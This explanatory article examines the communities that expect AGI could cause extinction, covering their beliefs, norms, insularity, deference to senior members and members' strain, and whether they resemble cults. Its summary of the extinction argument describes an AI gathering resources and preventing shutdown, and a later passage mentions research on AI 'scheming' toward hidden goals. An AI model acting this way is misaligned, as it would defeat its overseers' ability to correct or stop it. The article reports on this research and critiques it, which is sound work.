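# Psychology and Group Life in Communities That Expect AGI Could Cause Human Extinction, and Whether They Resemble Cults

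## The communities and what their members believe

Several overlapping communities hold that artificial intelligence may soon end humanity. They include the rationalist community, part of the effective altruism movement, the researchers and policy staff of the AI safety field, and campaign groups that want AI development paused or banned. Their members are concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and a few British cities, and much of their community life is online. Other people hope the same technology will make the world vastly better. Critics, journalists and some former members have for years compared the worried communities to cults or religions. Whether AI could cause extinction is a separate question from how the people who believe it live and treat one another, since a group could be right about the danger and still harm its members.

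Members of these communities often use four terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all the intellectual work people can do. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A person's p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is how likely they think it is that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Timelines are a person's estimates of when AGI or stronger AI will arrive. Someone with "short timelines" expects it within a few years.

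### The argument that AGI could cause extinction

The argument exists in many versions. Its common core owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave it a wide readership. In outline:

1. Companies are trying to build AGI. An AI that can do AI research could help design its successors, and these could become far more capable than any human. The usual word for such a system is superintelligence.
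2. Developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure what goals a system has acquired.
3. Intelligence does not bring good goals with it. Bostrom's name for this claim is the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.
4. Almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.
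5. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore come into conflict with humanity, and humanity would lose.

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, summarizes Bostrom's two claims in much the same way, although he is an AGI researcher hostile to the argument's proponents. Many proponents also point to competition. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that companies under pressure to race have to "cut corners", perhaps by skipping steps in oversight. A person can accept every step as plausible and still think the whole chain unlikely, or expect researchers to find a remedy in time. Much of the disagreement inside the communities is about these two points.

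### Who the communities are

The rationalist community grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Between 2006 and 2009 he published several hundred blog essays, known as the Sequences, on probability, cognitive bias and AI. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, the forum that came to host them. The essays teach readers to treat beliefs as probabilities and to revise them as evidence comes in. His book-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, brought in many more readers.

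Berkeley, California, is the community's physical centre. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a detailed essay by a critical outsider, describes a conference campus there called Lighthaven, which shares staff with LessWrong. In December 2025, nearly five hundred people filled a Berkeley music hall for the community's winter solstice ceremony. Some of them worked for organisations that build AI or try to contain it. Many other rationalists take part only online or at meetups in other cities.

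Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, before the forum existed, to bring about superhuman AI. Within a few years he came to think that doing so carelessly would be fatal. The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked for most of its history on the mathematics of the alignment problem, which is how to make a powerful AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Its leaders have since concluded that nobody will solve the problem in time, and they now campaign to halt the development of superhuman AI.

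Effective altruism (EA) took shape separately, around 2010, largely among Oxford philosophers and people who wanted to give to charity more rationally, and much of it has nothing to do with AI. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026), an insider's defence of the movement, leads with an estimate by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that it has saved about 340,000 lives, mostly those of young children in poor countries. Effective altruists choose causes by asking whether a problem is important, neglected and tractable. They took up AI risk by the same test, influenced also by longtermism, the view that the interests of the enormous number of people who may live in the future should weigh heavily in what we do now. On that view, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction is worth a great deal. The movement's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy,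 which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Much of that money has gone to the AI safety field, which consists of the researchers, policy staff, funders and training programmes that work to prevent catastrophe from AI. Olvera remembers it as a small technical field that became large and well funded as AI improved, and that now recruits through its own courses and fellowships. Many newcomers have no tie to EA and join because they care about AI, so she thinks the field is becoming a separate movement. Its members are hard to count because most of the people she knows in it work on specific matters such as computer chips, cybersecurity or export controls, and many of them would rather not carry the label "AI safety".

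The campaign groups want to stop or at least delay the technology. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds demonstrations and asks governments for a treaty that would pause the training of the most powerful systems. Stop AI, a smaller American group, has barricaded the offices of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* traces Stop AI's methods to the climate protesters of Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and quotes slogans such as "AI Will Kill Us All". Richer organisations work through the media. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 projects that produce videos and other content about AI safety. Labour unions and a conservative think tank have signed joint statements with such groups, though they may not share the groups'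 worst fears.

AGI enthusiasts expect nearly the opposite. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of the human mind, and many of them see AGI as the quickest way to do so. Accelerationists, who often use the tag e/acc (for "effective accelerationism"), appeared on Twitter around 2022. They want companies to develop AI as fast as possible with little regulation, and they regard the safety movement as a threat to progress.

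### Where they overlap and where they are opposed

The enthusiasts and the worriers have more in common than their disagreements suggest. Yudkowsky spent his youth on transhumanist mailing lists, Bostrom co-founded a transhumanist association, and plenty of rationalists still hope for the future the enthusiasts describe, provided someone solves alignment first. Some critics treat them all as followers of one ideology, which they call TESCREAL. Both sides believe that AGI is coming and will change everything. *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a survey by O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), suggests that one belief can encourage both outlooks. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than the others to name extinction or loss of control as their main worry (5% against 1%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

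In practice, people who fear extinction disagree most sharply about how to deal with the AI companies. The usual EA position, in Goertzel's account, is to fund alignment research and slow the most advanced work, while MIRI and PauseAI want AI development to stop indefinitely. The EA career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has for years pointed young people towards jobs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, where they might change things from within. So some members of these communities build the systems that others try to stop by blockading offices. But the two groups' views overlap. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

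### How widely opinion varies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, are at the most pessimistic end of the range. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. They hold that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will almost certainly die. According to Olvera, Will MacAskill, a co-founder of EA, found the book and its arguments disappointing. She describes people who put the chance of extinction above 50% as a loud minority within AI safety, and she suspects that many of them privately give lower odds and project certainty to spur action. This is her impression from conversations and isn't backed by a poll.

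Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a lower figure in September 2026. He personally estimated a chance above 10% that AI kills all humans within a decade, but added that the risk from current systems is low, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Raymond Arnold, who created the rationalists' solstice ceremony, had an estimate above 50% by 2025, in Duncan's account. Others avoid numbers, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who spoke in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

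These figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. Hubinger was talking about the death of every human within ten years. Hinton's and Arnold's figures are for catastrophe, which can include outcomes that people survive. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim, so a reader could agree with them entirely and still have a modest p(doom) if they expected governments to prevent anyone from building superhuman AI.

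Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to giving numbers at all. Gold argues that the public hears "10%" from a senior scientist as an expert estimate, when nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Rationalists would mostly agree that this evidence is missing. But they use a probability to express how strongly a person believes something, and they think even a rough number commits the speaker to a more definite claim than "meaningful risk" does. This defence is weaker when the number appears in a headline, because readers may not share that convention.

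Most AI researchers belong to none of these communities, and extinction is seldom what worries them most. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, 3.4% named existential risk and another 4.0% named alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were all more common answers. The survey also found that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, but it did not define AGI, so respondents relied on their own definitions.

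The UCL team took the result to show that extinction is too prominent in public debate. Karanam, the survey's main coder, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. The figure is also limited because respondents named their single greatest worry rather than estimating the probability of extinction. A researcher who thinks extinction is 5% likely might well name misinformation, which is already happening.

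In an earlier survey, the research group AI Impacts did ask for the probability, and the results were rather different. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half of the respondents put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who already feared extinction.

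The two results are compatible. Many AI researchers seem to regard extinction as a real but unlikely possibility, and few rank it as their top concern. The communities differ from them more in the priority they give the risk than in believing it exists. Both surveys may over-represent people with strong views (the UCL team's response rate was 7.6%), and both predate the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026, so opinion may have changed.

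The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published updated timelines on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human research team working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a higher bar than AGI.

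A few months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The forecasts changed mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. The forecasters calculated from it that progress at Anthropic is already about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4%. They published in haste and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. A member who takes such forecasts at face value would see the next year or two as decisive.

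### Why the cult question returned in autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Coxon announced his resignation in a post on X, writing that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Axios reported that the post had over 115 million views by the next day. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference to timing, since the public was already angry about data centres and readier to listen. Attention soon shifted from the warning to the people giving it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Coxon had spent formative years among London's rationalists. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, Josh Marshall wrote that it gave him pause that so many of the people predicting doom come from circles whose popular ideas he considers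 absurd, though he added that this absurdity would not make AI safe. Goertzel alleged that the resignation was part of an orchestrated EA media campaign. By late October, an essay by Gyges (2026) had bluntly revived the old cult accusation in its title, *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*.

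## How shared beliefs and norms form

People in every field learn much of what they believe from colleagues. Several of the attacks on Coxon were based on his past associations, but how people in this field learn from each other and whether outsiders can correct the field's mistakes matter more.

Social scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network that decides together what is true. The political scientist Peter Haas, who gave the term its usual meaning, applied it to professionals with recognised expertise on some public problem. They share values, beliefs about cause and effect, and standards for judging whether a claim is sound, but they can come from many disciplines. One of his examples was the network of scientists and officials who pressed governments to ban the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

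A profession controls entry through qualifications and can expel people for misconduct, but nobody licenses AI safety researchers. People in a social movement share a demand but may have different reasons for making it, so a PauseAI marcher may care about extinction, jobs or art. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* relies on this difference when it describes a "technical, existential-risk-focused community" that raised the alarm before it had built a broad political coalition. A subculture shares tastes, slang and a way of living. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety field, describes people who wear EA-branded clothes and say they like the community but don't agree with all the ideas. They belong to the subculture but perhaps not to the epistemic community. Many people in Berkeley belong to both and also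 join the marches.

### Four places where people learn the norms

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, the main academic study of AI safety as an epistemic community, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk have merged into one such community. "Epistemic culture" is the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's neutral term for the practices by which a field makes knowledge. She developed it by observing particle physicists and molecular biologists. Kruse and Silvast point out that she saw these cultures as changing over time.

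The study is qualitative, so it can show how a belief might spread, but not how many people hold it or how many would have held it anyway. Ahmed explained on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the team began with the FTX Future Fund, the grant-maker of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Early on they also examined the career site 80,000 Hours. They settled on four sites where, in their view, the community recruits people and produces knowledge at the same time: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed openly criticizes the field, and told UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that "a pretty niche set of ideas" had taken up policymakers' imaginations.

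**Forums and career advice.** The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and ends up building language models at a tech company while reading safety research in the evenings. The student learns to treat a career as a moral decision, made by argument and revised when the argument changes. 80,000 Hours teaches this norm by listing jobs under the problems that pass EA's test of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Ahmed objects that AI risk no longer counts as neglected, given the money now going into it.

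People also learn how to argue on the forums. Writers often begin with an "epistemic status", a note on how far readers should trust what follows. *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?* includes a note warning that its author is "not trying to be safe to defer to". No rule requires such notes, but readers reward the style with votes and attention, and writers adapt. One man in Berkeley told an interviewer that he developed his ideas by free association, then rewrote them with citations and explicit arguments before posting on LessWrong, because he expected rationalists to dismiss them otherwise. The AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, is more selective. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, people must earn "significant trust" from existing members before they can join, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

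People who take up forecasting learn to state their beliefs as probabilities and check them against what happens. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes an early example, a tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran with the AI Index from December 2018 to December 2019. Participants made 2,700 predictions on questions about AI research. The organisers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The average on the questions settled by then was 0.146.

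That is a respectable score, but the questions covered topics such as technical benchmarks. A newcomer who has learned to trust good forecasters on benchmarks may also trust their p(doom), where, as Gold objected, nobody has a track record. Timelines are easier to check. Ahmed wondered on the podcast what people who expected AGI in three to five years would be saying three to five years later. So far their forecasts have held up better than she seems to have expected, since the AI Futures Project's latest update moved its dates earlier because progress had been faster than its models projected.

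People in the field learn urgency from its research habits. Ahmed described people posting work on forums without peer review and building on one another's results very quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Mainstream AI researchers also post their papers before review, so speed alone doesn't distinguish the safety field.

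*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations in some substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Alignment researchers therefore seem to have adopted a norm of admitting uncertainty but not one of having outsiders check their work. A single coder assessed the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share citing independent checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie also didn't code a matching set of mainstream papers, which might have done no better.

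**Prize competitions.** People learn from prizes which questions funders care about. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities on three propositions: that AGI would arrive by 2043, that it would arrive by 2100, and that, if it arrived by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control. FTX went bankrupt soon afterwards, and Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the money would very probably never reach anyone. Open Philanthropy ran a successor the next year and gave $225,000 to six entries, according to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

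These contests paid people to change a funder's mind. That is a good norm for a funder to set, and a sceptic could in principle have won, but entrants had to argue in the funder's terms. Someone who thinks "AGI" is too vague to predict would have had to express that objection as a probability for it to count.

### "Taking ideas seriously" and "agency"

Rationalists admire two habits that help explain how a belief picked up on a forum becomes a career.

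"Taking ideas seriously" means working out all the implications of a belief and acting on them. Ian Leslie, in his newsletter *The Ruffian*, states this as a rule that once you're convinced of a belief, you must act on it. Most people don't, and may agree that factory farming is cruel but keep eating chicken. A person who takes the idea seriously gives up chicken, looks into whether eggs cause even more suffering per meal, and perhaps redirects a monthly donation to an animal charity.

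"Agency" means pursuing a goal by whatever means look likely to work, instead of following the normal route or waiting for permission. A patient facing a three-month wait for a specialist shows agency by ringing the clinic every morning to ask about cancellations. According to Leslie, a person with high agency will break convention even when society penalises it.

A community with neither habit would get little done about a danger that most people ignored. But ordinary inertia also protects people, because someone who never acts on clever arguments won't act on the wrong ones. Leslie finds nothing inherently wrong with these habits but thinks they become dangerous when a tight-knit group attaches them to harmful ideas. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an insider's account, Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs that have formed within the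 rationalist community, and in some of them these habits contributed to harm.

In theory, treating beliefs as probabilities restrains rationalists, because they can give a belief they consider 10% likely a tenth of the weight they would give a certainty. Longtermism weakens this restraint because it counts all future human lives, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing them is an enormous expected loss.

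### Deference to senior members

To defer is to adopt a view because someone you trust holds it. No one can check every argument in a technical field, so some deference is sensible. But it can make a view seem better supported than it is. If a hundred people hold a view because they trust the same three researchers, their agreement provides about as much evidence as three opinions.

In February 2023, a visitor to Berkeley tried to find out how people experience such pressures by formally interviewing fewer than ten people and talking informally with around 30, most of whom had some involvement in AI alignment. The visitor then posted 23 short vignettes on the EA Forum, using pseudonyms. In one, "Valentine" runs into an established professional by chance, and she invites him to an after-hours office party, a kind of event he hadn't known existed. There he has useful conversations with well-known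 alignment researchers. The experience reminds him of a computer game in which meeting the right character unlocks new events.

Nobody in this story tells Valentine what to think. But if newcomers find mentors and research ideas through invitations like this one, they have a reason to impress whoever invites them, and agreeing is an easy way to do it. Other vignettes describe people who keep quiet partly to protect their prospects. "Hamlet" came to find collaborators, and he avoids asking questions that might sound stupid because he fears people would dismiss him. "Taurus" doubts that a deal between Anthropic and Google is good for the world, but says nothing to his friends at Anthropic, partly because he may apply for a job there. "Aaron", who used to run a local EA group, comes closest to describing indoctrination. The discussion templates he received had the conclusions already filled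 in, so he steered conversations towards them and subtly pressured members to agree.

Aaron no longer endorsed his vignette by the time it appeared. In total, interviewees had withdrawn or weakened their support for nine of the 23 vignettes and strengthened it for three. The interviewer had chosen some of the stories because they were surprising, and had filled gaps with interpretation before asking the participants for corrections. About ten people's experiences, gathered this way, are good evidence that these pressures exist and fairly good evidence of how they work. They don't show how common the pressures are, or whether doctoral students in an ordinary chemistry department, who also worry about looking stupid in front of their professor, would have told similar stories.

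### How insular the field is

Critics go further and say that people in AI safety mostly talk to each other, so their errors go uncorrected. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested part of this by mapping who writes papers with whom. They left out citations, so the map shows who collaborates but not who reads whom. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. The papers were on AI safety or AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as biased hiring software. They used keywords to label each author as pure safety, pure ethics or mixed.

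| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Collaborations that stay within one field | 83.1% |
| Safety researchers' collaborations that are with other safety researchers | 73.5% |
| Ethics researchers' collaborations that are with other ethics researchers | 68.2% |
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors linked within five steps | 16.9% (21.5% expected by chance) |

If these researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of their collaborations would have been within a single field, so the divide is real. But the ethics researchers kept to themselves almost as much as the safety researchers did. The headline figure also seems to leave out ties to the mixed authors, who made up 51% of everyone with at least two papers. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the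 field labels at random. Most of that concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with safety and ethics, although Roytburg and Miller present it as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few people.

The study excludes preprints and forum posts. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, acknowledges the same gap and describes LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as central platforms for some of the communities involved. Both therefore miss much of what rationalists write, and they probably include many academics who work on AI reliability but have no connection with the rationalist community in Berkeley.

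*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on their views and knowledge, and found that their answers formed two clusters. People in the "AI as controllable tool" cluster tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People in the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and gave priority to safety research. The first cluster knew less about safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, although it is a central step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts.

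Field concludes that sceptics would worry more if someone explained the basic concepts to them. That may be right, but it is also possible that people who find the argument implausible stop reading about it, while people who find it gripping join a fellowship and learn the vocabulary there. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. Only 10% of those invited took part, and just 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single Cambridge fellowship programme with which Field was affiliated. The clusters also agreed on more than their names suggest, since 77% of all respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

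The Transformer essay on insularity argues that the AI safety field has built a parallel version of academia, with its own training programmes, outlets and funders, and that friendships, romances and shared housing connect many of the people in it. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, which Transformer discloses. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy.

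The essay gives two examples of the harm this may do. The first is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of an AI model do. It became fashionable in the safety field, and academics who study language software have complained that safety researchers keep rediscovering known methods. The second is research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals of its own. A group of researchers compared this work with the ape-language experiments of about 50 years ago, in which scientists badly wanted to find language in apes and read too much into the animals' behaviour. They noted that most claims about rogue AI behaviour come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed AGI might be near. These critics are hard to dismiss as hostile outsiders because they take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it.

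Inside the AI companies, pressure can instead lead people to understate the danger. A former OpenAI researcher told the publication Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Groupthink in Berkeley may exaggerate the danger while company lawyers and press officers play it down, and readers of the published papers can't easily tell which effect is larger.

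### Norms that reward disagreement

Members of this community argue constantly in public, including about central matters, which they would not do if they wanted only agreement. In January 2025, the EA Forum's *AI forecasting* page listed a post on how to prepare for AGI within three years and, close to it, a post suggesting that experts' timelines are longer than readers had been told. Effective altruist groups have twice offered five-figure prizes for the best criticism of their own work. Political views also vary. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* reports that in a 2024 survey of readers of Astral Codex Ten, a popular rationalist blog, 35% called themselves liberal, 30% social democratic and about 20% libertarian.

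Rationalists also bet on their beliefs because they think risking money discourages careless claims. In 2017, Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan paid him $100 upfront, since nobody could collect after an extinction, and Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by that date.

Members can still read their critics, whereas control over information is a standard item on lists of cult characteristics. But people in the Berkeley vignettes keep quiet mostly about colleagues, employers and friends, and the forums' habit of open argument gives them little protection if they criticize those people. A prize for criticism rewards a well-argued essay about the movement as a whole, but it doesn't help Taurus, who would have to tell his friends and possible future employer that their company may be doing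 harm.

### Whether other specialised fields look the same

AI ethics researchers also work largely in close circles. Those in the co-authorship study were nearly as insular as the safety researchers. *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes how its authors, who felt alienated among mainstream AI researchers, looked for people who shared their concerns. They found a community of critical scholars at Stanford, joined a reading group on a paper about eugenic ideas in AI, and affirmed one another's goals. Apart from what it read, the group was much like a campus AI safety group. The study by Ahmed and colleagues also comes from a close circle. It appeared in a special issue of papers on AI and power that had struggled to find a publisher, and one of the editors told Hendrix that the contributors had peer-reviewed each other's work. Close ties are common among university scientists in general, who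 marry one another so often that they call couples' need for jobs in the same town the "two-body problem".

Two features of AI safety are less common in other fields. First, a safety researcher's grants, friends and housing in Berkeley can all come from the same few hundred people, so changing their mind may put more at risk. A chemist's grants, friends and landlord are usually unconnected, and few of them depend on the chemist's opinion of a theory. Second, safety researchers can run experiments on present-day AI models, and many do, but nobody can yet run one on a superintelligence. They therefore have to rely more heavily on argument and on each other for the claim that matters most to them. Particle physicists also talk mainly to one another, but a wrong prediction shows up in the detector whether or not they all agreed on it.

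## What motivates members and the strain they report

People who take the idea of extinction seriously often change their jobs, cities and friends because of it. Fear can't be the whole explanation, because plenty of people fear nuclear war or climate change and stay in their jobs. In June 2026 Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, discussed the other reasons with Spencer Greenberg. Greenberg founded Clearer Thinking, a website of psychological tools, and his team had surveyed people in these careers about the strain they feel. Neither is a neutral observer, since 80,000 Hours has steered many people into AI safety and Greenberg's self-help book came out on the day of the episode. But Rodriguez's account is more useful because she admitted to motives that most people would keep to themselves.

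### Four motives

Rodriguez felt what she calls a high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real. She thought she had learned something important and true that few people were acting on, and she enjoyed the ideas themselves, "almost like a good sci-fi novel". She finds this awkward to admit, but therapists who treat people working on existential risk told her it is common. Greenberg wasn't surprised, because he thinks important knowledge that few others share is attractive whether or not it concerns AI risk. A person could get the same thrill from a conspiracy theory, so feeling it doesn't indicate whether a belief is true.

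A sense of purpose can long outlast the excitement. Greenberg said that having something important to work on gives life meaning and connects a person to others who share the work. Anna Salamon, who co-founded an organisation that runs rationality workshops, tentatively suspects in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022) that some people turn to AI risk hoping an emergency will clear away their habits and obligations and show them what they care about. One reader recognised the attraction, writing that in a fire every move is forced, and nobody has to weigh up difficult choices or feel awkward.

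Another rationalist remembered that in the years when AI risk dominated his life, everything felt epic. Even what to do with the rubbish at a workshop seemed to matter for humanity's survival. Others in the same online discussion said they had never felt this way. One would have much preferred a career building new things, and was disappointed that the world seemed to need disaster prevention instead.

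Moral responsibility feels different from purpose, although the same belief can produce both. After a good day's work, people with a strong sense of purpose may feel satisfied, while those with a strong sense of responsibility may think about what is still undone. A respondent to Greenberg's survey explained that the world's need is practically unlimited, so "no amount of work registers as enough". Greenberg borrows a distinction from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast, between "clean fuel", such as curiosity or pleasure in doing good, and "dirty fuel", which is harsh self-criticism. He concedes that dirty fuel often works, but thinks it takes a greater toll and that people who rely on it are more likely to burn out.

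Rodriguez used to tell herself that she wanted to work harder purely to have more impact. She now thinks she also wants people to admire her for it and her manager to think she is a good student. She described "a bit of a saviour complex", a feeling that she might be one of the few people who could make the difference. Greenberg also likes to feel special, but said this can get in the way of doing good. If three people knock each other over to be the one who rescues a drowning child, they want something besides the child's safety. Such feelings have sometimes done serious harm in small closed groups, but in Rodriguez's case they mostly led to overwork and guilt.

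A community can encourage overwork without meaning to. If people earn respect by doing the most good, some will compete over who works hardest, and Greenberg thinks they may carry on past the point where anyone admires it. Rodriguez noted that 80,000 Hours tells people to be ambitious, and she isn't sure how it could do so without making them feel guilty. *You're Enough* (2025), written by a productivity coach, describes many ambitious effective altruists as failing to meet unrealistic expectations of themselves. The coach, who averages under 40 hours a week because of chronic illness, would like people to treat working hours as they treat donations, where giving away 50% of one's income deserves admiration but giving 10% still deserves deep respect.

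Nobody has measured how common each motive is. Greenberg only suspects that wanting to be special drives a fair number of people. All four motives are probably familiar to cancer researchers and human rights lawyers too, so finding them in the AI safety field is not evidence against the field's beliefs. The motives help explain why people stay in work that makes many of them unhappy.

### The argument that every hour counts

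Many people in these careers find it hard to rest even when they are tired and know that rest would help. Behind this there is often a piece of reasoning, which in its plainest form goes:

1. AI may well cause human extinction, perhaps soon.
2. My work can make this less likely.
3. Nothing else I could do with my time matters nearly as much.
4. So every hour I spend on something else has a terrible cost.

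An example with invented numbers shows how strong the conclusion can look. A career lasts about 80,000 hours (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years), which is where the organisation 80,000 Hours got its name. If one person's whole career lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million, it saves 800 lives in expectation (8 billion people alive today ÷ 10 million), or one life for every 100 hours of work. Taking a two-week holiday, or 80 working hours, would then mean 0.8 fewer lives saved in expectation. A longtermist, who also counts future generations, would put the loss far higher.

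Rodriguez described the feeling this calculation produces when she said that time spent on board games or vacations is time not spent reducing existential risk, though probably few people make the calculation about their own holidays.

### Objections and replies

Most of the people who object to this reasoning do not dispute the danger itself. Greenberg pointed out that therapists usually go through the evidence for and against the feared event with an anxious client, but that this fails here because the client has normally studied the evidence at length and concluded that the danger is real.

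Late in 2022, the rationalist who remembered everything feeling epic published an essay on LessWrong about the fear of AI. He argued that a racing heart prepares the body to fight or run within minutes, and nobody reading about AI at a desk needs to do either. He concluded that the fear comes from some older pain, which the person avoids by thinking hard about AI. He compared this to alcoholism, because the thinking brings relief without addressing the cause, so the person needs more of it. He had been through severe depression himself, and he advised noticing the fear in the body, a little at a time, until it no longer drives the thinking. He said he wasn't denying the risk from AI, but he thought frightened people were in no state to reduce it.

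Some readers recognised themselves in the essay and were grateful. Others said they expected AGI to wipe out humanity but their inner life was nothing like this. Several complained that the essay made anyone who got angry at it seem to prove it right. One reader imagined a prisoner who will die of thirst in a few days behind a door with a five-digit code. Trying every code at one a second takes nearly 28 hours, so no particular minute matters much, yet the prisoner has every reason to hurry. A defender of the essay answered that the prisoner will still do better without a pounding heart. Other readers agreed with much of the essay but objected to its all-or-nothing tone, saying that people have always done good work while still sorting out their fears. The essay and the replies are good evidence that some people use AI risk in the way the essay describes, but they can't show how many do.

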